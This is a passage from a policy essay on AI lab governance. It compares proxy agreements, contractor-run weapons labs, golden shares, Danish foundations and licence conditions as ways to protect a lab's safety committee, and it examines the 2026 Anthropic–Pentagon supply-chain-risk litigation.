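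The Italian defence group now called Leonardo bought the American contractor DRS in 2008, and proxy holders ran the business for several years. When DRS became a listed company in late 2022, a looser special security agreement replaced the proxy agreement. Such an agreement lets the foreign parent put its own representatives on the board, but government-approved outside directors must outnumber them. The Pentagon agreed to let the owner have more influence because it thought the remaining protections were enough.

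The device also relies on contractors to report changes in their ownership. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that the Defense Department could not ensure sufficient oversight of these contractors. Some contractors had not reported foreign deals when they happened.

A proxy agreement would suit an AI lab better than most of the other devices discussed here, because it separates the owner's money from the owner's control. A founder could keep their stock while approved outsiders voted on the safety committee's members. Losing classified contracts would do little harm to a lab that earned most of its income from ordinary customers, so the government would need some other penalty to enforce the agreement.

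### Weapons laboratories that the state owns and contractors run

The United States owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons but hires private organisations to manage them. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the government owns the site, the plutonium and the weapon designs. The contractor employs the scientists, but it can't replace the key staff named in its contract, including the director, without the government's consent.

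Congress has also given these directors a role that the contractor cannot take away. Each year the heads of the weapons laboratories must report whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and the president must send their reports to Congress unaltered. An AI equivalent would be an annual assessment by a lab's head of safety that neither the chief executive nor the White House could edit.

The government's main sanctions against the contractor are cutting its fee and replacing it. In February 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed burst underground at a repository elsewhere in New Mexico, and the repository closed for almost three years. The National Nuclear Security Administration cut the contractor's fee for the year by about 90% and later declined to extend its contract. A new contractor, Triad National Security, took over in November 2018 and kept most of the staff.

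Replacing the contractor that runs Los Alamos is far easier than removing Sam Altman was for OpenAI's directors in 2023, when employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A dismissed contractor has no right to the plutonium or the designs, and most of the scientists stay because their work remains at the lab. But few organizations could manage the lab. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until security and management failures led the government to open the contract to competition. The university then became a partner in the consortium that took over in 2006, and it is also a partner in Triad, which replaced that consortium.

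State ownership also puts custody of a model closer to the president. A lab's chief executive could not take a government-owned model, but the president could more easily order its use, as presidents did when they moved atomic bombs to the armed forces.

### One share with a veto

When the British government privatised its defence industry in the 1980s, it kept a special, or golden, share in several companies. The share is worth £1 and cannot outvote other shareholders on ordinary business, but the company needs the government's written consent to change certain articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter. At BAE Systems, which builds Britain's submarines, these articles stop any single foreign investor from holding more than 15% of the votes and require a majority of British directors. A change made without the government's consent has no legal effect, so the government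 doesn't have to prove harm or seek a fine.

In September 2012 BAE and EADS, the European group now called Airbus, announced merger talks. The special share meant that no deal could go ahead without the British government's approval, and ministers used that power to demand limits on French and German state influence over the combined company. The talks collapsed in October, mainly because the German government objected, and Britain never had to use its veto.

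A special share lasts only as long as the government wants it. Britain also once capped the total foreign holding in BAE, but raised the cap and then dropped it in 2002. Its special share in the carmaker Jaguar was supposed to block a takeover until the end of 1990. In October 1989 the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, gave it up, and Ford agreed to buy Jaguar within days.

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, a Delaware corporation, in June 2025, the U.S. government received a golden share whose terms require the president's consent to move the headquarters or close certain plants. U.S. Steel's charter gives this power to Donald Trump by name while he is president. In September 2025 the company reversed a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use the share. So Delaware law can accommodate such a veto, and an American government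 is willing to use one.

For an AI lab, who holds a golden share matters more than how the share works. A share that let the president alone block changes to a safety committee would also let the president alone approve them. If the president and the lab's leaders were allies, the share would be a weak check on the lab. Requiring the consent of two holders, such as a federal agency and a state attorney general, would reduce this risk.

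### Danish foundations

Many of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, are controlled by foundations, which have no owners. The founder gives the foundation a controlling block of shares and writes its purpose into a charter. After that, neither the founder nor the foundation's board can change the charter alone. The board needs permission from the Danish Business Authority, which supervises commercial foundations, and changes to the foundation's basic purpose also involve Denmark's civil affairs agency. The Business Authority can remove foundation directors who seriously neglect their duties.

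The OpenAI Foundation looks similar to a Danish foundation, but it only has to give California notice of most changes, whereas a Danish foundation has to wait for permission.

This protects the foundation's charter and leaves the foundation free to vote as it likes. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds about 77% of the company's votes with around 28% of its capital. In 2025 Novo was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted to replace more of the company's board, and faster, than the directors did. On 21 October the company announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would step down. Stockholders elected replacements on 14 November, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chairman and a former Novo chief executive, became chairman of the company too.

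The foundation did not need any authority's permission because it was not changing its charter. Even so, a controlling owner had replaced a majority of the stockholder-elected directors within a month. If those directors had included a safety committee, its members would have been replaced too.

Danish authorities have also agreed to loosen a charter when a company needed money. The Carlsberg Foundation once had to own more than half of the brewer's capital, which limited how many new shares the company could sell. In 2007 the foundation obtained a change that let it hold a much smaller part of the capital as long as it kept most of the votes. Carlsberg then raised money from stockholders in 2008 to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control, so this was a milder concession than the ones OpenAI's nonprofit made, but a similar need for money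 prompted it.

The evidence that foundation ownership lasts is fairly good. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership, replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. This may be partly because founders are unlikely to put failing businesses into foundations. The result is also weaker evidence about safety than about durability, since a company can survive for a century while neglecting its mission.

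Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies owned by Danish foundations tended to perform better financially when the foundations kept more distance from them, for example by having separate boards. This is a correlation, and it concerns financial performance rather than caution, but it counts against OpenAI's claim that having nine people on both boards is simply good governance.

### A licence that freezes a veto

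The founder of the imaginary lab described earlier wants to abolish the safety committee's veto over the internal use of new models. If a majority can amend the charter, the founder and partner have enough votes to do so.

Now suppose Congress has created a licensing commission. Nobody may hold or run a model above a certain level of capability without a licence, and the lab's licence has this condition: *No one may use a new model until the safety committee approves it, and the licensee may not change the committee's powers without the commission's written consent.*

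The founder and partner can still pass their charter amendment, but the lab can't lawfully act on it. They have to apply to the commission, which publishes the application and hears from the committee's members. If the commission doesn't respond, the statute treats the application as refused, unlike the NRC's 60-day rule. If the founder orders staff to use the model anyway, an engineer who refuses is protecting the company's licence. If the commission suspends the licence, any cloud company that keeps supplying the lab is also breaking the law.

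A determined founder would then look for ways to keep the condition's wording and defeat its purpose.

| What the founder does | Why the condition fails to stop it | What the commission should add |
|---|---|---|
| Elects three friendly directors to the committee | The committee's *powers* have not changed | Consent for appointments and removals |
| Calls the next model an update | The veto covers only a "new" model | A definition based on test results rather than on names |
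| Moves the weights to a sister company or abroad | The condition binds only the licensee | A ban on giving weights to anyone without a licence |
| Merges the lab into a new company | The new company might apply for a fresh licence | Consent for indirect transfers, with all conditions carried over |
| Tells the committee very little | It still votes, but without the facts | Staff of its own and direct access to inspectors |

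Directors friendly to the founder are the hardest to deal with. If the commission approves every committee member, it can keep out the founder's friends, but it can also fill the committee with its own allies. A narrower rule would let the commission reject candidates only for conflicts of interest or lack of expertise, and would bar anyone from removing a sitting member without cause.

The founder could also break the rule openly and pay the fine. The AI Kill Switch Act's top penalty is $20 million a day, which the $131 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026 would cover for almost eighteen years. A fine of that size would deter a small company much more than a leading lab, so enforcing the licence would have to depend on the power to cut off a lab's computing and on criminal penalties for the people who give the orders.

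Some breaches would be justified. American nuclear operators may depart from their licence conditions in an emergency if necessary to protect the public, but a licensed senior operator has to approve the departure. A lab might likewise need to use an unapproved model quickly, perhaps to stop a cyberattack by another AI system. If the chief executive could declare the emergency, they could use the exception to avoid the rule. The lab could instead have to get consent from one committee member, who would need to be reachable at any hour, and report the use to the commission the same day.

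The commission could approve any change to the safety committee's powers because its members might want to work in the industry later, or because the president who appointed them might want the lab's help. Congress could guard against this by requiring the committee's consent as well. A founder allied with the president would then still need the agreement of directors whom neither could dismiss, unless the two persuaded Congress to change the law.

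## What is the case for leaving the checks in private hands?

There are serious reasons to let a lab's owners keep final authority. A licence that fixed a safety committee's powers would protect the committee even if its judgment were poor. It would also give the government more control over the labs, and it could keep a mistaken rule in force for years.

### Owners who can dismiss bad guardians

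*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), gives the fullest defence of an owners' override. It defines "guardians" as people who choose their own successors and can put a mission ahead of investors' profits, such as OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and no bonus scheme can reward them for something as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

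Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker with a reputation for progressive politics. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to let an eleven-seat board protect the brand's social mission. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine directors chose their own successors. Nobody could remove one of the nine unless a majority of them asked for it. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances and operations, but the board could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways the board reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

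For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then the board decided that Ben & Jerry's should stop selling ice cream in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not easily comply, because Israeli law bars businesses from refusing customers in one place while serving them in another. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

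Unilever bore most of the cost. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's main fund gave up a holding worth $111 million. Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value, but the company had reported disappointing results at about the same time, so the boycott probably explains only part of the fall. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to make the sales the directors had tried to end. He could sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

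Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman, which ended with most of the directors gone and Altman back in charge. The success of other mission-controlled companies does little to reassure them. The trust that controls Hershey exists to fund a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation spends much of its money on medical research, so both want their company to be profitable. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, might have to stop its company from making money.

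They therefore prefer Anthropic's original design, in which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could end the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power. They call this a "kill switch" and expect it to work mainly by deterrence, since trustees who can lose their positions will avoid unreasonable decisions. They doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really at risk. Even those who wanted to might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

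This is a lot to conclude from a few cases. Only two companies have had guardians whom investors had no legal way to dismiss. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. The Ben & Jerry's case also supports a different lesson. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, treats the unchecked parent company as the danger. Unilever had no kill switch, but the chief executive it chose still added a line to the 2021 announcement, against the board's wishes, saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel. Unilever then gave Zinger the local rights without the board's agreement.

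In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes. Fried and Reiter reply that Unilever acted for more than four years as if it could not remove the directors, and that this hurt the company. But the mission failed at least partly because the owner could get around the board.

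The larger problem with an override is that owners can also use it against guardians who are right. In 2008, by the Ben & Jerry's board's account, Unilever's chief executive for the brand proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If Unilever had been able to dismiss the directors, it could have replaced them and closed the factory. A supermajority rule protects guardians better when ownership is spread among many people who would have to agree. In a company with one owner, an override would make the guardians little more than advisers.

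Deterrence also makes mistakes hard to see. Fried expects that "the guardians will back off" if investors strongly oppose a plan (Gioino, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). Outsiders would then never learn whether the objection the trustees dropped was sound. Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society". They are confident that investors would leave trustees alone in a real emergency, but this assumes that investors would recognise one. People are likely to disagree about whether a model is dangerous until it has done some harm, and stockholders would mostly hear the company's side first.

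The paper's argument fits Anthropic less well now than when it came out in May 2026. Six months later, the company's stock market listing moved the override from investors to the founders and employees. Investors who wanted to remove a reckless trustee had no particular reason to protect the chief executive, but his co-founders and staff do.

An outside authority could instead remove guardians who seriously neglect their duties, as Denmark's Business Authority can. Owners could not use that power to punish a director for being cautious, but they would be stuck with guardians who were diligent and wrong, which may describe the Ben & Jerry's board. That is a serious drawback for an ice cream company, but it may be worth accepting for a lab whose models could help someone seize power.

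### A company that can refuse the state

Governments can misuse AI too. The Atomic Energy Commission could not refuse a president's order to hand over atomic bombs. A private company can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later talks over terms of use, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic refused to give up these limits, and the talks collapsed in February 2026.

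The government responded within days. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin, who describes these measures in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's supporting record "slim".

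Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two judges to one |
| Ruling | August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the designation was lawful |
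| Effect | Strikes down the wider measures | The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The appeals court in Washington did not dispute that Anthropic meant well, but its majority held that the 2018 act concerns "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, lists the evidence that Claude had declined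 to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 act as requiring malicious intent, like the other statute.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had not reported a decision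 by early December, so the September ruling still stands.

The dispute is good evidence that private ownership can divide power. Hegseth could not order Anthropic's executives to change their terms the way he could have ordered a general or the head of a Pentagon laboratory. Like the governors in the National Guard cases, Anthropic could go to court, because the government had cost it business and punished its speech. A government lab could not have made the free-speech claim, since the First Amendment protects private speakers against the government.

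Under state ownership, the executive branch could both hold a model's weights and decide how to use them, and any limit on that use might exist only in an internal memo. Congress could give the weights to a separate civilian agency, as it did with atomic bombs, but this time the agency would need a right to refuse the president.

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backed the government in court, argues that a supplier should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" and that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. This objection has some force, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its product for two purposes, not forbidding any operation, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. The objection is stronger when the military depends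 heavily on one company's model. The armed forces used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

A harder problem is that Anthropic's refusal lasts only as long as its leaders want it to. Terms of use are company policy, the easiest kind of rule to change. As far as Anthropic's public documents show, its management could drop both limits at any time without the Trust's consent. On 24 February, three days before the government's first measures against it, Anthropic weakened the pause promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The same leaders kept the two limits under pressure that week, and nobody outside the company had a veto over either decision.

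Anthropic says the exclusion that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure. A well-funded company whose founders control most of the votes could bear that loss. A lab with less money, or with an owner who needed the president's goodwill, might have given in. If the September ruling survives, a lab that builds limits into its models will risk exclusion from defence work, so future refusals will probably be rarer.

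Some owners will not want to refuse the government. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026, the month Anthropic's talks failed. Whatever limits that contract contains, it shows that the government does not need every lab's cooperation. If a president and a lab's owner wanted the same thing, private ownership would not stop them. Even a company that stands up to the government is not dividing power internally. The people who refused the Pentagon for Anthropic also hold Claude's weights and decide how the company uses it.

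Congress could make the refusal last by passing a law against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An AI company would then be legally required to refuse such work, even if a later owner wanted to accept it. The company would still hold the weights, so the law could keep the benefit of private ownership without depending on the owner's character.

### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

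A lab's board can rewrite a policy in a day, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Fixed rules have trouble when a technology changes unexpectedly, as civilian custody of atomic bombs did when engineers redesigned the weapons. Nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be able to do. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch weaknesses in software, according to Freedom Bunker. The government was handling Mythos across many agencies while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic. Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this quickly, and for that reason they see potential value in guardians inside the labs.

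But a rule can be easy to update even if no one party can easily change it alone. Suppose a lab requires its safety committee's approval for any model that solves at least 60% of a set of hacking problems. A year later, every new model solves 95% of them, even models that experts consider harmless, so the lab needs a harder test to pick out the dangerous ones.

If management can amend the rule alone, it can adopt a better test the same day. It can also choose a test on which its next model scores 58%, just below the pass mark. The committee would then never see that model, and outsiders might not notice for months. If the change instead needs an outside reviewer's consent, management has to send the reviewer the new test and existing models' scores on both versions. The reviewer publishes a decision within two weeks, and the old rule applies in the meantime. The lab still gets its harder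 test, but the reviewer can see that the pass mark is just above the next model's score and ask why.

The delay would matter less if the lab could tighten a rule at once and needed consent only to loosen it. American nuclear operators already change their quality assurance programmes in roughly this way. It isn't always obvious which changes loosen a rule. A new test, for example, might be stricter for one kind of model and more lenient for another, and the reviewer would have to decide such cases. A reviewer without technical staff might approve whatever the lab sent, and its consent would then mean little even though the process was open.

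Opponents of outside consent can also argue that rival labs already check one another, since anyone who misused one lab's model would face opponents with equally good ones. Fried and Reiter make the related point that the public gains less from slowing OpenAI alone, because Anthropic, Google, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and others have been catching up with it or may have overtaken it. Engineers whose project a cautious board had stopped could also take the work to another firm. Competition does provide protection at no cost to the government, but it works only while no lab pulls far ahead, and a rival might learn too late of a scheme that relied on an unreleased model.

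Competition also weakens the checks that labs impose on themselves. Fried and Reiter cite Anthropic's abandoned pause as an example, and they doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do the public much good, because other companies would rush to take the business the cautious ones gave up. They use this argument to warn regulators against relying on voluntary guardians, but it is also a reason to apply the same consent rule to every leading lab, because a company that has to wait two weeks for a reviewer loses much less if its rivals have to wait too.
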